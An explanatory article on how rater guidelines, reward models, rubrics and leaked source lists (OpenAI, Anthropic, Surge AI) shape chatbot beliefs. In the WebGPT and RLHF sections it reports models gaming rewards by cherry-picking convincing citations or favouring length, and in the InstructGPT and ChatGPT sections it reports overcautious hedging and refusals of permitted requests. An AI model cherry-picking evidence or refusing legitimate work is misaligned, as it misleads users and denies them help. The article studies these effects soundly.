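# How human rater guidelines and approved source lists shape model beliefs

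## How instructions to raters become model behaviour

Companies that build chatbots pay raters (also called annotators, labelers, trainers or tutors) to write sample answers, rank the answers a model produces and correct its mistakes. OpenAI has thousands of raters on contract, according to *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Raters work from rater guidelines, which are written instructions on what a good answer looks like and how to handle disputed subjects. Some also work from an approved source list, which names the websites they may use and often the ones they may not. Developers then train models on the raters' work, so a line in a guideline can change what a chatbot tells users about a vaccine or an election.

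In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes how a developer signs a contract with a data vendor and the two agree on a long document of instructions, with many corner cases and priorities. The data arrives in weekly batches. The early weeks are spent partly on calibration, and the developer can expect to discard a larger share of the data from those weeks.

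Raters might, for example, have a guideline to "prefer answers that cite official health bodies." This guideline can reach a model through the answers raters write, the choices they make between answers, a scoring checklist, or a second model that has the guideline in its prompt.

### Before the raters

Developers first pretrain a language model by training a large neural network on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The result, called a base model, does little besides continue text. In an example from Lambert, a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 continued the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, followed by rambling text about executive orders, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

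The base model has also learned contradictory claims, because people write contradictory things. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a developer may want a model to know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but not to assert it in half of its answers. Developers must therefore select among the claims, and they do this in post-training, the stage where raters and their guidelines come in.

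### Demonstrations and preference labels

Suppose a user asks how much vitamin D an adult should take. A rater following the guideline looks up the national health agency's figure and writes a short answer that names the agency. This answer is a demonstration for the model to imitate. The developer trains the base model on many such question-answer pairs, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining, which makes each token of the rater's text a little more probable. The training data doesn't include the guideline, but the model learns that answers to health questions name an agency.

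Preference labels can show that an answer resting on a wellness blog is worse, which demonstrations cannot do because they contain no bad answers. The rater sees two answers to one prompt and records which is better, often on a scale with several steps that the developer later reduces to a win or loss. The developer uses these labels to train a reward model, which predicts how highly an answer would rate. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes the reward model as learning the patterns in raters' preferences so that it can automate their decisions. Meta had separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, so it collected two kinds of label.

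The answer a rater prefers may be wrong because, as Lambert points out, it only has to be judged better than the other answer shown. If both answers give the wrong dose but only one cites an agency, a rater following the guideline would still choose the one with the citation.

### From a preference to a probability

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns scores into the chance of a choice:

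P(A ≻ B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, and r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the numerical scores that the reward model assigns them. The function exp is the exponential. P(A ≻ B | x) is the probability that a rater picks A over B, and it depends only on the difference between the two scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual labels as probable as possible.

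Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a brake the model would drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they part. Rafailov and colleagues write out the model that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty:

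π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In this formula, y is any possible answer, π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability in the starting model, which has usually already learned from demonstrations. The reward model produces the score r(x, y). The positive number β is the weight of the penalty. Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

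Z(x) cancels when we divide the probability of answer A by that of answer B, so the new odds of A against B equal the old odds multiplied by exp(gap / β), where the gap is r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The numbers in this example are invented. Answer A cites a health agency and answer B does not. Before the guideline, raters chose A half the time, so the gap was zero. With the guideline in force, they choose A 80% of the time, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap is ln 4, about 1.39. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often. At β = 1, the trained model gives A 80% of the time (counting only A and B), matching the raters' split. At β = 0.5, the exponent doubles, the odds become 16 to 1, and the model gives A 94% of the time. At β = 2, it gives A 67% of the time. The same labels can therefore produce a mild preference or a nearly uniform habit, depending on β, an engineering setting that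 the raters have no reason to know about.

The starting odds matter just as much. If demonstrations had already made A four times as likely as B, the same labels at β = 1 would raise the odds to 16 to 1. If the starting model produced A once for every 99 times it produced B, the same labels would raise A to only about 4%. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. Preference training reweights answers the model can already produce, so a guideline that governs both demonstrations and labels has more influence than one that governs labels alone.

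The formula describes an ideal endpoint, and real training only approximates it. The reward model may also learn something other than the rule. Answers that cite agencies are probably longer and more formal, for example, and a reward model may learn to score length instead of sourcing. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists response length, formatting quirks and raters' biases among the surface features that such models tend to overfit. A rule about sources could therefore end up training the model to write long answers. The guideline still shapes training when there is no reward model, because the method that Rafailov and colleagues propose trains directly on the labels and aims at the same optimum.

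### Rubrics and AI graders

A rubric makes the rule explicit. It is a list of criteria, often weighted, and in the scheme of Gunjal and colleagues the reward is a weighted share of the criteria met:

r(x, y) = [w₁c₁(x, y) + … + wₖcₖ(x, y)] / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

There are k criteria for the prompt x. Each wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ(x, y) is 1 if answer y meets it and 0 if not. The vitamin D question can serve as an example again, with the weights these researchers used for their categories. "Gives the correct daily amount" is essential (1.0), "cites an official health body" is important (0.7) and "mentions the upper safe limit" is optional (0.3). An answer that meets every criterion except the citation scores 0.65. One that cites an official health body and mentions the limit but gets the amount wrong scores 0.50. Anyone who reads the rubric can see how much the citation adds to the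 score, which nobody can see in a reward model trained on thousands of labels.

Rubrics also allow reinforcement learning in subjects where no program can check the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, treats this as the more demanding use of rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues tested it in medicine and science. One language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, and another scored answers sampled from the small model in training, 16 at a time. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the best variant beat training on a single 1-to-10 score by up to 31% in relative terms. Some of that gain may come from practice at satisfying rubrics, since HealthBench also grades by rubric, but the same method also gained up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

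A smaller comparison in the same paper is more relevant to guidelines. A model trained on a bare score from the grader reached 23.9% on held-out HealthBench prompts. This rose to 31.7% when the grader also had a reference answer to compare against, but no rubric. Training with rubrics reached 32.0% when a model wrote them without seeing a reference answer, 35.9% when it wrote them with one, and 34.8% when humans wrote them. So the people who write reference answers have about as much influence as the people who write criteria. If the reference answers follow the health-body rule, a model that writes rubrics from them can pick up the rule without anyone stating it.

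The most direct method replaces human raters with an AI grader, a model that scores answers by written rules. The rules can go into its prompt word for word. Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the early large-scale example. In Lambert's account, a model receives a prompt, two answers and a principle from a written list, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Its choices then serve as preference labels. In the same method, a model also criticises and revises its own drafts against the principles, which produces demonstrations. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes experiments that gave the grader either a simple question about which response was better or a detailed preamble resembling the instructions given to human annotators. The grader's rules can also come from company specifications, the long public documents on how a model should behave.

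Price drives the shift from human to AI labels, since Lambert puts a human preference label at a dollar or more and an AI one at under a cent. The textbook's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. In the worked example, if human raters follow the health-body rule 80% of the time and an AI grader follows it 99% of the time, the gap rises from 1.39 to ln 99, about 4.60, and at β = 1 the trained model gives A 99% of the time. The labels no longer reflect the judgment of raters who ignored the rule, perhaps because it made no sense for the question in front of them.

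AI graders still depend on human instructions. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training models for national use, notes that developers ultimately validate AI graders against labels from human experts, so inconsistent labels make the check unreliable however good the grader is. It cites an analysis of human evaluation guidelines from major language-technology venues, in which 77% had at least one flaw, such as an ambiguous definition or an unaddressed edge case. That analysis covered research guidelines, and nobody has run a comparable count on commercial ones, most of which are secret.

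### How companies enforce a guideline

Guidelines affect a model only to the extent that raters follow them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes the usual ways of checking raters' work. Managers slip in "gold" tasks with predetermined answers and measure how often each rater matches them. They also measure agreement between raters who judged the same item. When scores are too low, they retrain raters or discard data. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT project screened applicants with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with its researchers.

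*Auto-Features* (2026), which describes a dataset of car features in adverts, documents one such clean-up. The researchers compared the labels from 44 rater accounts with those of a language model, using kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. They had decided in advance to flag accounts that scored poorly against both the model and other raters, but no account met that test. They still removed two accounts, with kappas of 0.03 and 0.23 against the model, after a manual check confirmed that both had misread the task. They replaced the labels on the 30 affected records with the model's, and agreement between humans and the model rose from 0.687 to 0.693.

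This procedure is harmless for car features, because no one disputes whether something is an alarm or a steering wheel. On a disputed subject, it would remove raters who disagree with the guideline, and agreement would rise just as it did here. No one could tell from the numbers alone whether a rater misunderstood the guideline or understood it and thought it was wrong.

Raters know that the scores they receive decide whether they keep working. The headings of *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers in the United States, include unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and loss of access to work. A rater in that position has good reason to guess what the client wants. Some raters have an AI do the work instead, and Cox reported that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for this. Labels made that way reflect the other model's preferences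 instead of a human's reading of the rules. Unclear rules also add noise to the feedback, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that they can bias it systematically.

An approved source list, such as the one that leaked from the contractor Surge AI, takes effect before any of these checks, by limiting what raters can write or verify. If raters may consult only listed sites, their demonstrations draw only on those sites. When they compare two answers, a true claim supported only by a banned site looks unsupported, so the answer containing it loses. This can happen even if no rater has a view about the banned site. In the formula, the list shifts both the starting odds π₀ and the scores r, and the two effects multiply. Gold tasks will not reveal these effects if the people who wrote them used the same list.

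### Whose judgment a rater supplies

Whether any of this is objectionable depends on what raters are for. Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, distinguishes three roles that developers tend to conflate.

Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. A fitting instruction is "Which best fits company policy?" It makes sense to use gold labels and to remove raters who diverge. Designers may overrule a rater whenever they like, because a rater who disagrees with them has by definition made a mistake. Outsiders who dislike the result can complain only to the company, but at least it is clear who is responsible. The InstructGPT paper says openly that its researchers were aligning the model to their own preferences.

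When raters serve as *evidence*, they tell the designers something the designers do not know. A question of fact calls for raters with relevant knowledge and wording such as "Given what you know, is this true?" Agreement among them is a good sign. If the question is what a community finds offensive, the pool should mirror the community, and disagreement is part of the finding. In either case, designers need a reason to overrule the raters. By the same logic, so does anyone else, and anyone with a reason may object, as a pharmacist might challenge a dose.

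Under *authority*, raters settle a question because of whom they represent, as a kind of "mini-legislature" drawn at random from the public. An instruction might ask them whether the system should be able to produce a given output at all. The designers must accept the answer even when they disagree. Screening raters for agreement with the company removes their authority, because they no longer represent the public. Objections would then concern who was included in the pool and who was left out.

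The health-body sentence looks like extension, though its subject is fact. Coyne's example of a question for knowledgeable raters is whether a medication dose is correct. The guideline has raters defer to a health agency on such questions instead of judging the truth themselves. A rater who is a pharmacist and knows that an agency's page is out of date must still prefer the answer that cites it. The rule has a decent defence, since most raters are not pharmacists, they work fast, and a health agency will be right more often than a hurried guess. But the defence fails where agencies are wrong or contradict one another, and the rule leaves raters no way to say so.

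Some of these roles combine better than others. Coyne finds evidence and authority the most plausible pair. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict, for example, both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. Extension and authority contradict each other. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because they aim at different standards, except when designers simply want the model to track the facts. In that case, which could fit the health-body rule, designers should pick raters who can track the facts and let them do so. Many published instructions don't make clear which role they intend. An instruction to make outputs "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves a rater unsure whether to follow company policy, community standards or conscience, which may partly explain why raters often agree so little. Coyne thinks it is worse when a company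 publicly credits its raters' independent judgment while privately filtering them for conformity. Blame for the model's answers then seems to shift to raters who were never free to use their own judgment.

### What counts as a model belief

In the sense that matters for guidelines, a model belief is a claim or judgment that a model states or acts on consistently across wordings and settings. This definition does not depend on whether the model has inner experience. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a similar behavioural definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked directly. The definition used here also covers what the model does when nobody asks.

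The notion has empirical support, at least for strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 16 differently worded prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains, including kidney disease screening. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For the most capable models, a single number per case, inferred from some of the responses, predicted the others well. Weak models were much less coherent. The test covered only yes-or-no unknowns, and a single number may not predict responses about a contested political judgment as well.

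By this standard, the health-body guideline may not change any beliefs. If A and B recommend the same dose and differ in a citation, the label trains the model to cite. If they recommend different doses, the label also affects which dose the model recommends. A rule about sources therefore affects beliefs mainly where sources conflict.

Companies can give a model such a rule more cheaply through the system prompt, a set of instructions that a finished model receives at the start of a conversation and that doesn't change its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes the distinction in philosophers' terms: a model's standing representations would lie in its weights, and its momentary ones in the activity that a particular prompt causes. When another product uses the model with a different prompt, the model loses a rule that was in the system prompt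 but keeps one it learned in training.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared how deeply prompting and training instil beliefs. They gave a Llama model false facts, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, either through the most convincing of 20 system prompts or through further training on 40,000 invented documents. Both versions used the false temperature in related tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. The researchers then told the models to answer from first principles, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the false claims, while the trained models mostly kept them, except for absurd ones such as an inverse-cube law of gravity.

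That training was much more like pretraining on documents than like ranking answers, so it shows that weights can firmly hold a planted belief, but not whether raters' labels plant one as deeply. The question is hard for outsiders to study in commercial models. Lambert observes that because industrial training is closed, there is no measurable way to check whether a model's behaviour matches the instructions its raters received.

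## OpenAI's published instructions for judging answers and sources

Outsiders can check more than usual about two early models because OpenAI published long papers on them between December 2021 and March 2022. WebGPT searched the web and cited what it found, and InstructGPT was a forerunner of ChatGPT. Each paper describes what the company told its raters, how it used their work and how the resulting model behaved. Both models were versions of GPT-3, which is now several generations out of date. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), a first draft, offered guidelines for researchers and raters, partly taken from material the company already used for RLHF, but most of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists of direct instructions to the model.

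### Judging answers by their references

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser. The model could search Bing, follow links and quote passages, and it then wrote a paragraph-length answer citing those passages. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Raters produced about 6,000 demonstrations by answering questions with the same browser. They also made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of the model's answers, each taking roughly ten minutes. Ten of the raters came from the freelance site Upwork and 46 from Surge AI, and the five most active supplied about half the data.

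For each comparison, a rater read the first answer, rated the trustworthiness of the references it relied on, and marked each claim for relevance and for how well it was supported. The rater did the same for the second answer, then compared the two on points such as coherence and gave an overall verdict. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Raters did not have to find out whether it was true. Nakano and colleagues thought that independent research would be difficult and subjective, while two raters can more easily agree on whether a passage backs up a sentence. The instructions put unsupported information first among the factors for the verdict, ahead of whether the answer dealt with the core question.

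Training used only the overall verdict from each comparison, and the researchers merged "much better" with "better". A rater's low opinion of a website therefore affected training only if it changed which answer the rater chose. For most of the project, raters could skip everything except the verdict in 90% of tasks. The researchers tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

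The best version of WebGPT was trained on the demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. It generated 64 answers to each question, and the reward model selected the one it scored highest. The raters' comparisons therefore determined which answer a user saw without changing the weights of the model that generated it. Raters preferred these answers to the unfiltered model's answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward model.

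OpenAI also kept a very short list of banned sites. It removed links to Reddit and Quora from what the model saw, to stop it copying answers from them. The model therefore couldn't cite either site, even though OpenAI hadn't banned them for being unreliable.

### What the WebGPT results can and cannot be traced to

Raters preferred the best model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. They used the same comparison procedure that had produced the training labels, so they judged the model by the standard it had been selected to meet. Nakano and colleagues considered this fair because the demonstrators had worked to very similar criteria, but a flaw in the instructions would not have shown up in the score.

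In a second test, the researchers removed the citations from WebGPT's answers and asked new contractors to compare them with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. They gave these contractors a much shorter guide and told them to check doubtful claims with a search engine. The contractors preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues trusted this result less, because answers are hard to check without references and Reddit users often want an original explanation more than a researched one.

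TruthfulQA was a harder test of sources. It consists of questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, better than GPT-3 but worse than humans. OpenAI attributed part of the shortfall to the model sometimes quoting unreliable sources. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, WebGPT replied that thought alone can make a wish come true.

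The researchers believed that WebGPT repeated fewer misconceptions than GPT-3 because it had an incentive to prefer reliable sources. They attributed this incentive to Bing's filtering of the results and to the instructions, which asked for trustworthy references. They did not train a version whose raters lacked that instruction, so the guideline's effect can't be separated from the search engine's. They also wrote that WebGPT "did not seem to take on much of this nuance," referring to their rules on rating sources.

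Other habits are just as hard to trace. The researchers collected 64 answers to "What does a wedding look like?" from the version trained on demonstrations alone. Of these, 20 included the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on a specific culture other than American. The researchers named pretraining, search results, the contractors and their own team as possible influences.

### Sources that raters find convincing

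Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure gave the model an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters would find convincing, even if those references did not fairly reflect the evidence. This incentive comes from the definition of "supported". Suppose nine studies find that a supplement does nothing and one finds a benefit. If the model quotes only that one, a rater who checks the claim against the quotation will mark it as supported. The rater never sees the other nine studies and isn't required to look for them. Choosing the best of 64 answers makes the problem worse, because the model can visit many more websites and the reward model then selects whichever answer looks best supported.

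The evidence that WebGPT had already begun to do this is thin. The researchers pointed to its tendency to accept a question's assumptions. They also tested it with a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each of 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions. One affirming question was "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" Affirming questions seemed to draw inaccurate answers more often, though the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. Models of every size rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the largest model rejected them most often.

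But the argument does not depend on that experiment. The researchers expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions, where one-sided evidence is easier to assemble and harder to notice. They also worried that citations made WebGPT look more authoritative than GPT-3, which could lead users to rely on it too much. They proposed debate as one remedy, with models learning to find evidence both for and against a claim. A rater would then see at least some of the evidence that a single model had an incentive to omit. An approved source list would not solve the problem, since a model can also cherry-pick from reputable sites.

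### Two orders of priority for InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, wanted GPT-3 to carry out all kinds of requests, from brainstorming to summarising. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. Their flags and rankings each had to agree with the researchers' at least 75% of the time, and their written replies had to average about 6 out of 7. The test therefore favoured people who saw sensitive material much as the researchers did. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge.

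These raters wrote demonstrations and ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking K answers produces K(K − 1)/2 preference labels, so ranking nine answers produces 36.

During training, raters had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, so the model was allowed to provide something dishonest or potentially harmful if a user asked for it. For the final evaluation, the researchers told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". They had put off using that order in training because the model would have had to refuse some requests. Deciding what it should refuse is hard because different products carry different risks, and a model that learns to refuse may also turn down innocent requests.

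The instructions printed in the paper were for evaluating InstructGPT, and its training used the opposite priorities. Under the printed instructions, raters should prefer the more truthful and harmless answer in most cases. They can choose a much more helpful answer if it is only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject isn't a high-stakes one, such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, raters should consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

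The same document settles some questions of fact. It says an answer should not state that Hillary Clinton has served time in prison. If a user asks why she went to jail, the answer should refute the premise, so "It's not totally clear" is also wrong.

Although training prioritized helpfulness over truthfulness, InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters probably found invented facts unhelpful, so preferring helpful answers would usually have meant preferring truthful ones too, except when a user wanted something false.

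Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility" and the reward model had learned the raters' preference for cautious answers. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. The instruction doesn't appear in the printed excerpt, and the researchers did not retrain the model without it, but this is a plausible example of a sensible rule about tone changing what a model asserted.

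InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories. The researchers attributed this to a shortage of such questions in the training data. A rule about refuting false premises has little effect on training if raters rarely see questions with false premises.

### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and WebGPT's 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues called the InstructGPT figure quite high for such a complex task, but if chance alone would produce about 50%, it is a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. A separate group of raters from the same vendors, who took no screening test, agreed more often, 77.3% of the time. To save money, usually only one person labelled each comparison, so most disagreements went undetected.

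The unscreened group, whose work did not train the model, also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 by about the same margin. The researchers also divided raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the excluded group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The reward models had evidently learned more than the quirks of a few individuals. But all the raters were contractors from the same vendors working for the same company, so these results are little evidence of how other people would choose.

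According to the paper, the model learned the preferences of a particular set of raters, who were mostly English-speaking and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. Their instructions, the fact that they were paid, and who paid them all influenced those preferences. The researchers counted themselves as a second influence, since they wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers were a third because they supplied most of the prompts for the comparisons. OpenAI had chosen those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

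Ouyang and colleagues said they were not claiming that any of these people were the right source of preferences. Their experiments did not vary the instructions given to raters, and they wrote that the exact effect of different instructions on raters, and in turn on the model, needed more study.

### Looser and tighter instructions in 2022

Anthropic gave its raters much more freedom. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), its researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Workers saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. In other conversations, they tried to provoke the model into harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to formalise,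 so a long rulebook would have partly defeated the purpose of collecting it.

About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic judged them mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and did not test whether they agreed about what was helpful or harmful. Much of what the model learned about helpfulness and harm must therefore have come from these workers' unwritten views. The researchers gave them one firm rule, that "lying isn't helpful", and thought this was presumably why the models became somewhat more honest.

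DeepMind took the opposite approach with Sparrow, a chatbot that could retrieve evidence from the web. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether replies violated specific rules. Developers can see from these labels what was wrong with a reply, whereas WebGPT's overall verdict might reflect a bad source, a missing answer or a clumsy paragraph. If a rule turns out to be mistaken, they also know which labels it affected. However, a reply can be bad in a way that no rule mentions.

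In Coyne's terms, OpenAI's raters extended the researchers' judgment, while Anthropic's came closer to supplying evidence of their own.

### The political guidelines of February 2023

Less than three months after ChatGPT's release, conservative commentators began accusing it of liberal bias. One of their examples, according to The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules*, was its refusal to write an argument for using more fossil fuels. OpenAI responded on February 16, 2023, with the post *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* and released "a portion" of its rater guidelines with it, titled *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*. Kopytoff (2023) reported in *‘I can’t answer that’* that the guidelines dated from July 2022 and that OpenAI had updated them in December.

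One part of the guidelines covered "culture war" topics, with abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights as examples. The assistant should offer to describe some viewpoints, and should break loaded questions into simpler factual ones where possible. It should not side with a political party or judge a group as good or bad. If a user wants an argument for a position, the assistant should generally write one unless the position is inflammatory or dangerous. The guidelines define this as promoting things that led to massive loss of life, such as genocide or slavery. Even then, the assistant may describe the arguments that historical people and movements made.

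The guidelines also say that the assistant should write an argument for using more fossil fuels "without qualifiers". Critics had previously found ChatGPT refusing this same request. OpenAI may have added the example after the complaints, or the rule may already have been in force but failed to change ChatGPT's behavior. The post called any biases that emerged despite the guidelines "bugs, not features", but it gave no agreement rates, sample labels or test results that would show which explanation is correct.

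A later test found that the neutrality depended on how the user phrased the question. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* reports that ChatGPT usually refused when asked directly for its political opinions, but answered directly about 80% of the time when the prompt forced it to choose from a list of options. The test does not show which way the answers leaned, and few users ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. It suggests that ChatGPT had learned to decline a certain kind of question, which does not mean it had no consistent judgment on the subject.

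OpenAI left out the rest of the guidelines and the clarifications it gave raters in weekly meetings. It said it was working on sharing aggregated demographic information about the raters, but the post contained none. The published list on political topics also doesn't specify which sources raters should trust, or how they should distinguish a controversy from a settled question that some people dispute. The Verge gave the example of climate change, where right-wing outlets promote the discredited view that the warming is part of a natural cycle. A rater who considers the cause of climate change controversial could claim to follow the guideline by rewarding an answer that describes several viewpoints, while one who considers it settled could claim the same by rewarding an answer that attributes the warming to humans.

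## The leaked list of approved and banned websites at Surge AI

OpenAI's political guidelines did not specify which sources raters should trust. A far more detailed document from Surge AI, the contractor that had supplied most of WebGPT's raters, became public in July 2025. Surge had left it on Google Drive, where anyone with the link could open it, and Business Insider obtained it. The document was a spreadsheet listing websites that Surge's raters could use, and others they had to avoid, while fine-tuning Anthropic's models. According to the extracts in beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*, other project files showed that Surge was working to make the model sound more human, avoid offensive statements and cite documents more accurately.

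An Anthropic spokesperson said a vendor had created the spreadsheet "without our involvement" and that Anthropic could not validate the contents because it had only learned of the spreadsheet that day. Surge declined to comment on this point. It locked the files soon after Business Insider contacted it, and said it took data security seriously, restricted documents where possible and was looking into the matter.

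### What raters could and could not use

The permitted list from Surge AI (2025) has 126 entries, including a few repeats, and the banned list has 55. In the table, an entry that Surge filed under two subjects is counted only under the first.

| Field | Permitted | Banned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and health | 29, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Mayo Clinic and the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 8, including the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), PubMed and *The Lancet* |
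| Universities and science | 28, including Harvard, NASA and arXiv | 8, including Stanford, Wiley and the Cochrane Library |
| Law | 26, including Justia, Oyez and the Federal Register | 1, the US Supreme Court |
| Computing | 18, including GitHub and IEEE Xplore | 4, including IBM and PCMag |
| General | 15, including Project Gutenberg and PR Newswire | 12, including Wikipedia, Reddit and Quora |
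| Finance | 10, including Bloomberg and The Motley Fool | 4, including Investopedia and Goldman Sachs |
| News | 0 | 8, including *The New York Times*, Reuters and the BBC |
| Images | 0 | 7, including Flickr and Unsplash |
| Other government | 0 | 3, including the Library of Congress |

The permitted list has many government sites, but Surge filed them under subjects such as law and medicine. It has no news section. The sites closest to a general news source are Bloomberg, which Surge filed under finance, and PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases.

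Neither list was complete. Surge described the permitted sites as examples and the banned ones as "a few common sources that are now disallowed," which suggests that raters were once allowed to use some of them. Raters had to run every page through a check on the project's live server, whose result overrode the spreadsheet. The checking tool, which did not leak, therefore determined which pages raters could use. Anthropic's denial was about the spreadsheet and does not establish who decided what the tool would reject.

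Some accounts of the lists contain mistakes. For example, Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* names the National Institutes of Health (NIH) among the permitted sites. The permitted list doesn't include the NIH, and the banned list includes PubMed, the NIH's index of medical papers.

### Why Harvard and not Stanford

Surge gave no reasons for its choices. Unreliability might explain the bans on Reddit and Quora, but not most of the others. Raters could not use the Cochrane Library, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, but they could use Seeking Alpha, where investors post their opinions on shares. They could use psychology preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) from PsyArXiv but not biology preprints from bioRxiv. Accuracy is also unlikely to explain why Surge approved Harvard and banned Stanford.

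Copyright disputes explain the banned list better. Reddit had recently sued Anthropic, and *The New York Times* was suing OpenAI and Microsoft. The publisher Ziff Davis was also suing OpenAI, and the court's *Opinion and Order* (2025) in that case names IGN, Mashable, PCMag and Everyday Health among its properties. The litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World adds MedPage Today. All five are on the banned list. With Reddit, the *Times* and The Athletic, which the *Times* owns, they make up eight of its 55 entries. But copyright can hardly explain the ban on the FDA or the Supreme Court, because US law gives no copyright in the federal government's own works.

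Sites could be on the permitted list without a licensing deal. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell and Morningstar told Business Insider that they had no agreement with Anthropic to use their data in training.

A better explanation may be that the checking tool looked up whether a site had opted out of AI training. Sites can opt out in a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) that should not take their content. Anthropic tells site owners that blocking its crawler, ClaudeBot, signals that their future material should be excluded from its training data. Each web address has its own robots.txt file, so two sites with the same owner can have different rules. Surge's lists split at least two pairs of related sites. Raters could use Open Library but not Archive.org, although the Internet Archive runs both. They could also use the Defense Health Agency's website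 but not the medical library of the Military Health System, which the agency helps to run. A ban based on reliability or a dispute with the owner would probably have covered both sites in each pair.

Opt-outs would also account for the missing news section, since news publishers block AI crawlers unusually often. Some make an exception for a company that pays them. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) lists *The Wall Street Journal* among the outlets that admit OpenAI's crawlers but block others. Surge's raters could not use the *Journal* in their work for Anthropic.

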